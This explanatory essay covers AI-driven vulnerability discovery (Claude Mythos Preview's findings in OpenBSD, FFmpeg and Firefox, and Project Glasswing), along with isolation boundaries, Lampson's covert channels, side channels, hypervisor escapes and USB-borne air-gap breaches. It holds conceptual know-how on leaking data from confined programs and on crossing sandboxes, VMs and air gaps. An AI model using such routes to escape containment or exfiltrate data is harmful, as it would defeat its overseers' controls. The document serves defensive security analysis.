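On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too dangerous to release publicly. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company put each program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test its guess. Anthropic ran many copies of the model, each starting from a different file, and used another copy to discard unimportant reports.

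One of the programs was OpenBSD, where the model found a 27-year-old flaw that had been there for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. Computers on the internet send data in numbered pieces, and the receiver reports which pieces have arrived. OpenBSD's kernel keeps a list of the gaps. It checked the end of each reported range, but not the start. This was normally harmless, but a start about two billion places from the real position made the kernel's arithmetic overflow, so the same number counted as both below a gap and above everything received so far. The kernel then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the end of the now-empty list, and crashed. An attacker could crash the machine this way from anywhere on the internet.

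A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Ozment and Schechter estimated that about 40 old flaws remained, so finding one more is consistent with their estimate. Finding several dozen might not be, but Anthropic didn't say how many of the other findings were that old or that serious.

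The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many websites use to process video. Researchers had tested FFmpeg heavily by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. An attacker needs a single video frame with 65,536 slices to trigger it, and ordinary frames have only a few. Random inputs are very unlikely to contain such a frame, but someone reading the code can work out that it would cause trouble. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.

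A flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, is more directly relevant to isolation. A program inside a virtual machine could use it to write to the host computer's memory. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in an operation the language cannot check. The model did not manage to turn the flaw into a working exploit.

### Firefox

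Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has given the most detailed account of using AI to find flaws in one program. The older models it tried produced too many false alarms. Newer models could build and run a test for each suspected flaw, so Mozilla could discard those that the tests did not confirm. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that a search with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and one with Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150.

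The public catalogue has only a few entries for the 271 flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla groups the flaws its own staff find. Three entries covered 316 flaws, including the 271. Three other entries credit Anthropic by name, but they are for flaws it had reported earlier, so they are not evidence that only three of the 271 were real or important.

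Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It gives a high rating to any flaw that causes certain kinds of memory error, whether or not anyone has written an exploit for it. An attacker usually has to combine several such flaws to take over the browser. Some of the flaws Mozilla described were 15 or 20 years old.

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. This increase resembles the first year in the table, when r rises and many old flaws are removed. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and many worked long days.

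Earlier hardening also helped. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering shared objects that the browser's more privileged code relied on. Mozilla had responded by locking those objects by default instead of fixing each case separately. Its engineers later found many attempts at the same kind of escape in the logs of the AI search, and the lock had stopped them.

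### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. The partners have published few details, so outsiders cannot check most of these findings.

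More is public about Anthropic's own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, which had found 23,019 suspected flaws by May. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6 per cent of those they checked were real. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by the same day in May, 1,596 flaws had been reported to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of them.

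Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, went through Anthropic's public ledger in September. The company had 26,153 findings by then, and the ledger listed 2,736 of them, including 202 marked as fixed and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but he took these figures from Anthropic's own pages. He also noticed that the ledger's count of fixed flaws didn't match Anthropic's dashboard, which listed 421 as patched.

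The model seems to overrate the severity of its findings. In April Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. In May the reviewers agreed that 62.4 per cent of the flaws it had rated high or critical were that severe. Among the findings in the ledger by September that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. The samples differ, but the maintainers know best how people use their software, so their figure is probably the most reliable.

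Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Even if he is right about that, patching would still be slow, because the delay occurs after a model finds a flaw.

### What the public catalogue counts

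The main public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives a number to each published flaw. *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, counts the entries by month. The counts total 47,801 for 2025 and about 100,900 from January to 21 November 2026.

| Month | All entries, 2025 | All entries, 2026 | High or critical, 2025 | High or critical, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
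| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1,804 | 2,035 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,650 | 1,770 | 2,561 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,757 | 1,667 | 5,422 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,004 | 1,718 | 8,491 |

The catalogue can grow because people record flaws differently, even if the software has not changed. In February 2024 the Linux developers gained the right to assign their own CVE numbers and began giving them to thousands of routine bug fixes. Mozilla, by contrast, has grouped 316 flaws into three entries. If it listed each flaw separately, the catalogue would gain hundreds of entries, but Firefox would be no less safe.

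Counts of "high severity" flaws can grow for a similar reason. In January 2022 about half of new entries had no severity rating, compared with 4 per cent in January 2026. Some of the long-term growth in these counts therefore comes from people rating flaws that they would once have left unrated.

But these practices don't explain most of the rise in 2026. Linux made its change two years before the rise, and nearly all entries already had ratings by January. Epoch AI (2026) looked separately at 21 major companies and projects, to leave out less reliable sources. These companies and projects published about 2,500 entries rated high or critical in July, around five times their monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks that AI has almost certainly made flaws easier to find, but that part of the rise may come from more people looking.

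The rise slowed in the autumn. Entries grew by 22 per cent from August to September and by 14 per cent from September to October. At the pace of its first three weeks, November would end only slightly above October. The slowdown could mean that entries are at the top of the bulge in the stock model, or that the people who check and publish flaws are working as fast as they can. The catalogue doesn't show which, because it records when each flaw was published, not when the code was written.

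### Whether "the defects are finite"

Mozilla concluded from its experience that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would soon be able to find them all. It had three reasons for thinking so.

1. Mythos Preview could find every kind of flaw that the best human researchers can. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed. If the tools miss nothing that people can find, this advantage disappears.
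2. The model found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla therefore doubts that later models will discover whole new kinds that people cannot understand.
3. Programmers built Firefox in separate parts so that people could reason about whether each one is correct. The program is complex, but only up to a point.

A footnote adds that if AI does more of the programming, software could become too complicated for people to understand. The difficulty of finding flaws might then grow at least as fast as the tools improve. Mozilla thinks people must still be able to understand critical software such as browsers and operating systems.

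Any program that stops changing has a finite number of flaws, but that number could be 10,000. The second reason is also weaker than it looks, because a model that searches the way people do would find flaws that people can understand, whatever else was in the code. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview found another 271 flaws in Firefox after Opus 4.6 had searched it. The two searches were not equally thorough, and Mozilla was improving its methods at the same time. Still, someone who had seen Opus 4.6 run out of new findings might have wrongly concluded that few flaws were left.

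Mozilla's claim would have better support if a new, stronger model searched Firefox just as hard and found very few flaws. Mozilla's monthly figures end in April, at their highest point, and in May it wrote that it still had flaws left to find.

Firefox is also still changing. Android's history shows that most memory errors are in recent code, so removing old flaws solves only part of the problem. If AI tools let programmers write five times as much code with the same density of flaws, a rises from 100 to 500, and r must rise from 0.1 to 0.5 to keep the stock at 1,000. Programmers can keep a down by checking code before they release it. Mozilla plans to use its AI system to check each change as programmers make it, and Carlini and colleagues expect this kind of checking to favour defenders in the long run.

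Some fixes add flaws of their own. If each removal adds *f* new flaws on average, the stock settles at

a / (r × (1 − f))

With f at 0.1 the stock is 11 per cent larger than before, and with f at 0.5 it doubles. If f reaches 1, each fix creates as many flaws as it removes, and the stock grows without limit. Rescorla assumed f was zero, to make the case for finding flaws as strong as possible. An edit can also turn a harmless mistake into a vulnerability. The mistake behind the FFmpeg flaw dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Hurried programmers fixing hundreds of flaws at once, or AI systems doing it for them, could make more harmful edits, although Mozilla has not reported how many of its fixes went wrong.

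### Patching takes longer than finding

A flaw remains useful to attackers until somebody has checked it, written and released a patch, and the owner has installed the patch. If a project receives reports of 100 flaws a month and can fix 20, its backlog grows by 80 a month, and a better tool for finding flaws makes it grow faster.

Glasswing's search of open-source software has found flaws faster than maintainers have fixed them. Anthropic says a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but if that average includes only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic believed it had reported to them. Some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Even at the rate implied by a higher count, 421 patches in about five months, fixing the rest of Anthropic's findings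 would take more than 20 years. The rate will probably increase, and many of the findings are minor or false, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, as XZ Utils did.

Companies with paid engineers have fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed more flaws in April than the open-source projects had patched for Anthropic in five months. Anthropic reported that businesses using one of its products to check their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So r may rise a lot for browsers and large companies' software but hardly change for the small libraries they often use.

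### Discovery and exploitation

Attackers use very few published flaws. Google counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, about one for every 530 entries in that year's catalogue. MITRE counted 182 exploited flaws, about one in 215 of those it reviewed. MITRE's count is higher partly because it includes flaws that attackers used only after a patch existed. Both counts predate Mythos Preview, so they can't show whether attackers' use of new flaws has grown as quickly as defenders' searching.

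Few people used to have the skill to write exploits. RAND found that the group it studied developed most of its exploits within a month, which still meant weeks of skilled work. In a test by Carlini and colleagues, the AI model Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mozilla had already patched these flaws, so the test resembles an attack in which someone studies a patch and then targets people who have not installed it.

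Capable AI models make slow patching more dangerous. The software industry usually waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after the patch if one comes sooner, so that owners have time to update. But an attacker with a capable model may need only a day to work out the flaw from the patch. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

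AI also changes Rescorla's argument. He advised against routinely reporting flaws partly because p, the chance that an attacker would find the same flaw, seemed small. If one AI model can find a flaw for a few thousand dollars, someone else with a similar model can probably find it too. Garrity identified 18 flaws that someone had already patched before Anthropic reported them. Such models are also becoming easier to get. In October 2026 Anthropic widened access to its most capable models for qualifying professionals, with fewer restrictions on security work. As p approaches 1, reporting a flaw becomes better than hiding it whenever secret attacks would do any damage.

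Reporting flaws does the most good where owners install patches quickly, because this keeps C_pub low. Browsers that update themselves come close to this. For many routers and cameras, and for the 44 per cent of Android devices that are too old for the latest fixes, r is close to zero, and a flaw lasts as long as the device does. Publishing such a flaw helps attackers find it, but the owner has no patch to install and must replace the device or isolate it from potential attackers.

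## What isolation changes for an attacker

Isolation is a relation between a computer and something else. To describe it fully, we have to say what the computer is isolated from, in which direction, and what enforces the separation. For example, a laptop with its wireless switched off is isolated from the internet, but not from the person typing on it or from a USB stick plugged into it.

The direction of a one-way link depends on what the owner fears. A water company might want its head office to see the pressure readings from a pumping station without letting anyone outside the station send commands to the pumps. It can install a data diode, a link whose hardware carries data only one way, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. This protects against sabotage from outside, but a spy in the station could still send out its secrets. An archive of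 secret documents might install the same device the other way round, so that new documents can enter but nothing can leave. This protects against theft, but a file that destroys the collection could still get in.

### From processes to air gaps

Most isolation boundaries rely on software, although a data diode relies on the physics of the fibre. The weakest boundary in common use surrounds a process, a running program with its own area of memory. A container is a group of programs that the kernel keeps apart from others on the same machine. A virtual machine, or guest, has its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor keeps it apart from other guests and from the real computer, the host. An air-gapped machine has no network connection, wired or wireless, to less trusted machines.

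| Boundary | What the two sides still share | What must fail for an attacker to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Kernel, processor, memory chips, usually files and the network | The kernel, or the permissions on a file |
| Container | Kernel, processor, memory chips | The kernel, or a setting that gives the container too many privileges |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor, processor, memory chips | The hypervisor, one of its simulated devices, or the processor |
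| Separate machine | A network, often administrators and passwords | Any service the machine offers on the network, or the secrecy of a password |
| Air gap | People, portable drives, suppliers, the building | The checks on what people and suppliers bring in, or the assumption that no physical signal gets across |

A flaw in the Linux kernel can therefore let an attacker out of a container but not out of a virtual machine. *Dirty Frag*, a forum post from May 2026, compares the effects of one such flaw on both. The attacker in the virtual machine started with more privileges than the one in the container, but could corrupt only the guest's kernel and never reached the host. This informal comparison covers only one flaw, but the result is what we would expect from the design.

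The table's order is only a rough guide to strength. If two separate machines share an administrator password, someone who steals it from one can log in to the other. A virtual machine with no network connection may be much harder to escape, because the attacker has only the hypervisor and the processor to attack.

### What a remote thief needs

Suppose a clinic keeps its patients' records on the computer that runs the greeting program, and nobody has added the length test. A thief in another country must get data into the machine, run code on it, and get the records out.

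If the machine is on the internet, the thief can send the hostile name in and get the records out over the same connection. The thief still has to make the exploit work, but can use the connection to send one version, see whether the program crashes, adjust the address and try again with almost no effort.

Now suppose the clinic disconnects the machine, and its staff type names at the keyboard or copy them from a USB stick. The program still has the same flaws, but the thief has to get a hostile name onto the stick or persuade somebody to type it. The exploit also has to work as written, because the thief can't see what went wrong and adjust it. Even if it works, the records stay in the clinic until a stick or an accomplice carries them out.

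Multiplying the chances of each step gives the chance of the whole theft only if the steps are independent, and they may not be. Suppose the thief has a one in ten chance of getting a file in, an even chance that the exploit works and a one in ten chance of getting the records out. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is 1 in 200. If the employee who carries the file in on a memory stick will also take the stick back to the thief, the chance rises to 1 in 20.

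Some attacks work without sending any data out of the isolated machine. Code can wipe the records, alter the doses in them or stop a pump, and the worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges in Iran this way. Isolation still limits the attacker, who cannot steer the code once it is inside and has to decide in advance what it will do and when. Ransomware, which encrypts files until the owner pays, can also work on an isolated machine by displaying its demand on the screen, but the criminals cannot threaten to publish records they never received.

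An attacker can also corrupt something that the owner will willingly take off the isolated machine. If a software company compiles its products on such a machine, and the compiler contains a trap door like Thompson's, the company itself will deliver the trap door to its customers.

If the owner deliberately runs an untrusted program inside the boundary, the attacker does not need a way in. The program still needs a way out to steal data, but it can damage the machine it runs on without one.

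### A thousand attempts a day or twelve files a year

Isolation also limits how often an attacker can try. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each attempt has a probability p of 1 in 100,000 of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, a networked machine that receives 1,000 attempts a day has about a 97 per cent chance of being compromised within a year. If staff carry 12 files a year to an isolated machine, and every file contains an attack, the chance is about 0.012 per cent. Each file would need about a 26 per cent chance of success for the isolated machine to be as exposed as the networked one.

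Real attempts are not independent, because whether an exploit works depends mostly on whether the machine has the flaw it uses, and that usually doesn't change from one attempt to the next. Suppose one machine in 1,000 has a flaw that each attempt exploits with a probability of 1 in 100, and the other 999 don't have it. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 100,000. But even 365,000 attempts can succeed only against the one machine in 1,000 with the flaw, so a networked machine picked at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised within the year. An isolated one has a chance of about 0.011 per cent. Isolation therefore cuts the risk by a factor of only about nine, compared with about 8,000 when attempts were independent.

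Attackers also learn from their failures, so over a network the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. The computer's owner can learn from these attempts too, and block an address that keeps sending strange requests.

The files that cross an air gap may also be more dangerous than the average attack over a network. Much of the attack traffic on the internet comes from automated scans that try the same few tricks everywhere. Someone who goes to the trouble of getting a file carried across an air gap has probably found out what software is on the other side. If each of the 12 files had a one in ten chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed within the year would be 72 per cent. The original calculation is therefore reasonable for indiscriminate attacks but a poor guide to the risk from a patient attacker who has chosen this machine.

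### Lampson's confinement problem

An attacker whose code is already inside a boundary may find ways out that the owner never thought of as connections. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program, such as an income tax calculator, on private data. Even if the operating system stops the program from reading anything except the figures the customer gives it, the program could still pass those figures to its author. The customer would usually never find out, whereas wrong sums would leave a wrong answer as evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

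He listed seven ways the data might leak. The program could keep the figures in memory until its author next ran it, write them to a permanent file, put them in a temporary file that the author could open, or send the author a message. Designers can block these four fairly easily once they have noticed them, but the other three are less obvious.

- The author receives a copy of the customer's bill. If the bill can be any of 1,024 amounts, the choice of amount carries 10 bits of information.
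- Some systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. By opening or closing a file that it is only allowed to read, the tax program can change whether the author's program is able to write to it. Each change conveys one bit.
- The program can work the processor hard for a while and then rest. Another program on the same machine can tell the difference, because its own work slows down and speeds up.

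Lampson divided the leaks into three classes. Storage channels use something that one program can change and another can read, including whether a file is locked. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, carry messages the program is supposed to send. Covert channels, such as a program's effect on the system's load, are not meant to carry information at all. Later writers often use "covert channel" more broadly, to include hidden uses of storage.

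Total isolation would solve the problem by never letting the confined program call any other program, including the operating system. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", since a program that shares a processor with others is already, in effect, calling the system. He proposed instead that any program the confined one calls must either be confined too or be trusted by the customer. The customer would also fix in advance whatever outsiders can observe. For example, the customer could work out the bill from published prices before the program runs, and the system could slow the program down or add pointless disk activity until its load matched a set pattern.

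Steven Lipner objected in 1975 that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", in a passage quoted in lecture slides from Portland State University (2007). According to the slides, the problem comes from sharing itself, because the more efficiently programs share a machine, the more each can detect of what the others are doing.

Lampson also suggested an easier option: accept some leakage and limit its rate. How much this helps depends on the secret. At one bit a second, a program would need about 32,000 years to send 127 gigabytes, roughly the memory of a large server, but just over two minutes to send a 128-bit encryption key. If the owner replaces the key every month, the leak must stay below about four bits a day to prevent the whole key from getting out before it is replaced.

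Lampson admitted that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Four decades later, the seL4 kernel's confidentiality proof still does not cover timing channels.

### Spectre, Meltdown and later leaks

In Lampson's problem, the isolated program is built to send the secret out. A side channel leaks information from a program that is meant to protect it, through effects such as how long an operation takes. Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers made public in January 2018, showed that most modern processors had side channels serious enough to undermine the boundaries in the upper part of the table.

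Both come from a method of making processors faster. Fetching a number from main memory is slow, so the processor predicts which instructions will come next and carries them out early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded instructions may already have copied data into the cache, a small, fast memory, and the copies stay there. A program can tell which places in memory are in the cache by measuring how quickly it can read them. If the discarded instructions used a secret number to choose which place to read, the timing reveals the number.

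Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory, because the affected processors briefly used forbidden data before the permission check took effect. Spectre made the processor run another program's instructions early, along a path the program would not actually have taken, which left traces of that program's secrets. Neither attack required a mistake in the software.

Spectre affected practically all chips, and many ran significantly slower after the fixes, according to TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks*. Researchers have found new variants ever since. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reported one called Branch Target Reuse in September. It involves just-in-time compilers, which produce machine instructions while a program is running and are used in both browsers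 and the Linux kernel. When such a compiler replaces old instructions with new ones at the same address, the processor may still make predictions based on the old ones. On Linux machines with Intel processors, the researchers used this to read the scrambled form of the administrator's password from an ordinary account. TechRadar gives the rate as 5.4 to 5.7 kilobytes a second, depending on the chip, which is slow for copying a disk but fast enough to steal a password or key.

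Owners can't always tell whether their processors leak data. In July 2025 AMD disclosed two side channels in some of its server chips and believed that its newest design, Zen 5, did not have them. According to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026), AMD has since said that Zen 5 does have them and disclosed a third leak. By 12 November 2026 Google had blocked attacks from one virtual machine on another or on the host. Programs inside the same virtual machine could still spy on one another until the customer installed a patch, shut the machine down completely and started it again.

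Neither company has reported any use of these three leaks by criminals or spies. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for a virus, because reading a cache leaves few traces. But an attacker must already have code running on the same processor, and someone in that position often has quicker methods.

### Flaws in hypervisors

One quicker method is to attack the hypervisor. It has far fewer features than an operating system, but it still has to process requests from every guest, some of which may be hostile.

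On 4 March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, released patches for three flaws in VMware's virtualisation products. Its notice, *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025), acknowledges signs that attackers had already used all three. Someone with administrator rights inside a guest could combine them to take over the host, and with it every other guest. The security company Rapid7 (2025) pointed out that attackers could not use the flaws directly over a network, because they first needed privileged access to a guest.

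Paganini (2026), in *CVE-2025-22225 in VMware ESXi now used in active ransomware attacks*, reports that CISA has confirmed that ransomware gangs have used this flaw in VMware's hypervisor. The security company Huntress found evidence that attackers may have had a working exploit since February 2024, more than a year before the patch. In an intrusion that Huntress detected in December 2025, the attackers appear to have entered through a device meant to give employees secure remote access. They then used an administrator's account to move between machines, and only then attacked the hypervisor, with tools that worked on up to 155 versions of VMware's software. Defenders stopped them before they did any damage.

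On 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported a flaw in a virtual machine monitor. Carlini and colleagues wrote that a hostile guest could easily use it to crash the host, but they did not name the product. The same day, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), about a similar flaw in Firecracker, its software for running many small virtual machines on one host, and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. Neither company has said whether the two flaws are the same. The Firecracker flaw could let a guest's administrator crash the monitor or, under further conditions, run code on the host. It was in an optional feature that is off by default, and it did not affect Amazon's own services.

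Firecracker's designers expected that someone would eventually escape from a virtual machine, so they put each one inside a second boundary, called the jailer. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw in the jailer that could let someone overwrite files on the host. Two boundaries still help, since a flaw in one is usually not enough. But both depend on the Linux kernel, which enforces the jailer's limits and contains KVM, the hypervisor that Firecracker uses. An attacker who takes over the kernel through KVM therefore gets past both boundaries.

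Researchers disclosed two serious flaws in KVM in 2026. One of them, Januscape, had gone unnoticed for about 16 years, according to The Hacker News (July 2026). A guest could use it to crash the host, and its discoverer, Hyunwoo Kim, said he also had an unreleased exploit that took full control. Google paid $250,000 for the discovery, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*, a July notice to the university's administrators, listed no known attacks.

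The other KVM flaw became public in November. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), researchers rented a virtual machine from the cloud company DigitalOcean and read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory, which can include other customers' data. Branch Target Reuse would take about nine months to copy that much. On their own server, the researchers also changed the host kernel's memory. There were no reports of anyone using the flaw outside research. Programmers had introduced the flaw in 2022 while fixing a different security flaw.

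Both KVM flaws affect only hosts that allow nested virtualisation, in which a guest runs its own virtual machines. The November flaw affected only AMD processors, and many cloud companies escaped it because they had not enabled nesting on those processors. Turning nesting off was also the quickest defence against Januscape. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, advised Ubuntu Linux users to do this five days after the disclosure, when patches for all seven affected versions were still pending.

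In all of these cases, the attacker first had to control a guest. That is a real obstacle on a company's private servers, but hardly one in a public cloud, where anybody can rent a guest. It is no obstacle to a program that the owner has put in a virtual machine because it might be hostile.

### When the host is the attacker

A hypervisor protects the host from its guests and the guests from one another. It does not normally protect a guest from the host, which can read all of the guest's memory. A hospital that rents a virtual machine therefore has to trust the cloud company's staff not to read its data, and trust the company to keep attackers out of its servers.

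Some AMD processors have a feature called SEV-SNP that is meant to protect guests from the host too. The processor encrypts the guest's memory, so the customer has to trust AMD's chip but not the hypervisor. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes how researchers at the CISPA centre in Germany got around it. An attacker who controlled the host could run code inside the protected guest and recover a private encryption key from it. AMD had released its main fixes in 2025. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers two more attacks by a host on its guests, which followed in November 2026. Both expose the guest's data, and Mior also lets the host forge the reports that customers use to check that the protection is working.

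AMD doesn't promise that SEV-SNP will stop every attack by a malicious hypervisor. Researchers found that such a hypervisor could spy on protected guests through features for managing the cache and memory. AMD replied in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* that SEV-SNP is not designed to resist these side channels. A customer who reads only that the guest is "isolated from the host" would not learn about this exclusion.

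### What isolation costs

A networked computer can install a patch within hours of its release, but an isolated one has to wait until somebody brings it, which may be months later. AI models can now work out an exploit from a published patch, so Carlini and colleagues advise owners to install updates sooner, which is hard to do across an air gap.

The earlier figures give a rough idea of whether this cancels the benefit. Suppose late patches make an attack through each carried file 100 times more likely to succeed, so that p is 1 in 1,000. Twelve files a year then give a chance of 1.2 per cent, still far below the 97 per cent for the networked machine. Daily updates would mean 365 files a year, which at the original 1 in 100,000 give a chance of 0.36 per cent, about 30 times that of 12 files. Daily updates therefore reduce the risk only if monthly ones would make each file more than about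 30 times as dangerous. These figures again assume independent attempts, and they overstate the danger of a signed update, whose origin the machine can check before opening it.

Isolation also makes it harder to notice a break-in. Many companies send records of their machines' activity to an outside security firm, which can recognise an attack because it has seen the same one at another customer. The owner of an isolated machine can't use such a service unless someone carries the records out or the owner installs an outward data diode, which lets data leave but not enter. With the diode, analysts can watch the machine but can't intervene remotely, and an intruder has a way to send data out. Without it, an intruder may go unnoticed for a long time.

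People also still need to move files and equipment in and out of an isolated system. Staff bring files on USB sticks, engineers plug in their laptops to service equipment, and suppliers deliver replacement parts. Attackers who can't use the network will study each of these as a way in. Some owners make every file pass through a checking station. The station blocks known viruses, but it has to open untrusted files to inspect them, so it needs patching and can have flaws too. Converting documents into a very simple format, such as plain text, is safer because the program that reads them can then be small. Conversion removes formatting and anything else the simple format can't hold, and it doesn't work for software.

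People also get tired of isolation. An engineer who has to drive for an hour to change one setting on a pump has a good reason to install a modem, perhaps only for the weekend. If nobody removes the modem, the machine has a connection that isn't on any site plan and is probably still missing several months of patches.

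## How isolated machines have been breached

In nearly every publicly known breach of an air-gapped network, somebody carried the attack across on a USB drive, usually without knowing it. Researchers have also sent data across air gaps by sound, light, radio and heat, but nobody has publicly confirmed a real attack that used these methods. Some supposedly isolated networks were never isolated, because somebody had left an ordinary connection in place.

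### Attacks carried on USB drives

In 2008 someone plugged an infected USB drive into a laptop at an American military base in the Middle East. The drive carried a worm called Agent.btz, which used autorun, a Windows feature that could start a program as soon as a drive was connected. The laptop was on US Central Command's network, and the worm spread from there to classified and unclassified networks. In a conference talk, Mordechai Guri (2018), who studies air gaps at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, said the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing the worm. He also said someone had left the drive in a car park, but the account that William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, published in 2010 doesn't mention this. The military banned USB drives for more than a year. It isn't publicly known whether any secrets reached whoever wrote the worm.

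Stuxnet, a worm that came to light in 2010, exploited a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, so it ran as soon as someone opened an infected USB drive's folder. At Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time, though outsiders can't tell how many the worm had broken. Stuxnet also infected roughly 100,000 computers elsewhere but did them little harm, because it was designed to act only on machinery arranged like the plant's. Press reports differ on whether a recruited insider or an unwitting contractor brought it into the plant.

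Other attackers have tricked people into starting the malware. Ramsay, a set of spying tools from 2019 and 2020, gathered Word, PDF and ZIP files into a hidden folder. Schneier on Security's *Ramsay Malware* describes a module that attached a copy of Ramsay to every program on a removable drive, so that anyone who later ran one of those programs on an isolated machine would infect it. Researchers inferred from this module that Ramsay's makers were targeting isolated machines, though the module is weaker evidence of that than finding Ramsay on such a machine would be.

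A similar trick was still in use in 2025. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes tools that the security company Zscaler discovered that December and attributes to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. One tool hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts that have the same names. When someone plugs the drive into another computer and opens what looks like their own document, they start the malware. Another tool uses a connected computer to put the attackers' commands on the drive, in a hidden folder disguised as the Windows recycle bin. On the isolated computer, it carries out the commands and saves the results in the same folder, to be collected when the drive is plugged into a connected computer again. Park doesn't name any isolated network that the tools entered.

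The evidence is better for GoldenJackal, a group that spies on governments and diplomats. Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe* reports that the security company ESET traced an attack on the air-gapped systems of a South Asian embassy in Belarus to 2019. A program on a connected computer copied other programs onto any USB drive that staff plugged in. When staff moved the drive to an isolated computer, a program already running there installed the copied programs without the user having to click on anything, according to ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024). The Hacker News (2024) reports that the group used completely new tools against a European Union government body between May 2022 and March 2024. In that attack, some infected computers collected files, some passed on commands and others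 sent the stolen files out.

Kaspersky and Symantec revealed ProjectSauron in 2016. Its operators prepared USB drives with an area of several hundred megabytes that Windows did not show, and used it to carry stolen files out of the isolated network. They seem to have relied on a person who knew what the drive was for. The Hacker News (2021) lists ProjectSauron among the few toolkits whose operators prepared the drives themselves. Kaspersky never found out how the attackers first ran their code on the isolated machines.

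### What 17 toolkits had in common

ESET (2021) compared the 17 toolkits then known to attack air-gapped networks, four of which had emerged in the first half of 2020. All 17 attacked Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcuts or autorun files. Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handled shortcuts over the previous decade, so fixing the one that Stuxnet used had not ended the problem. All the toolkits did some spying, even Stuxnet, whose main purpose was sabotage.

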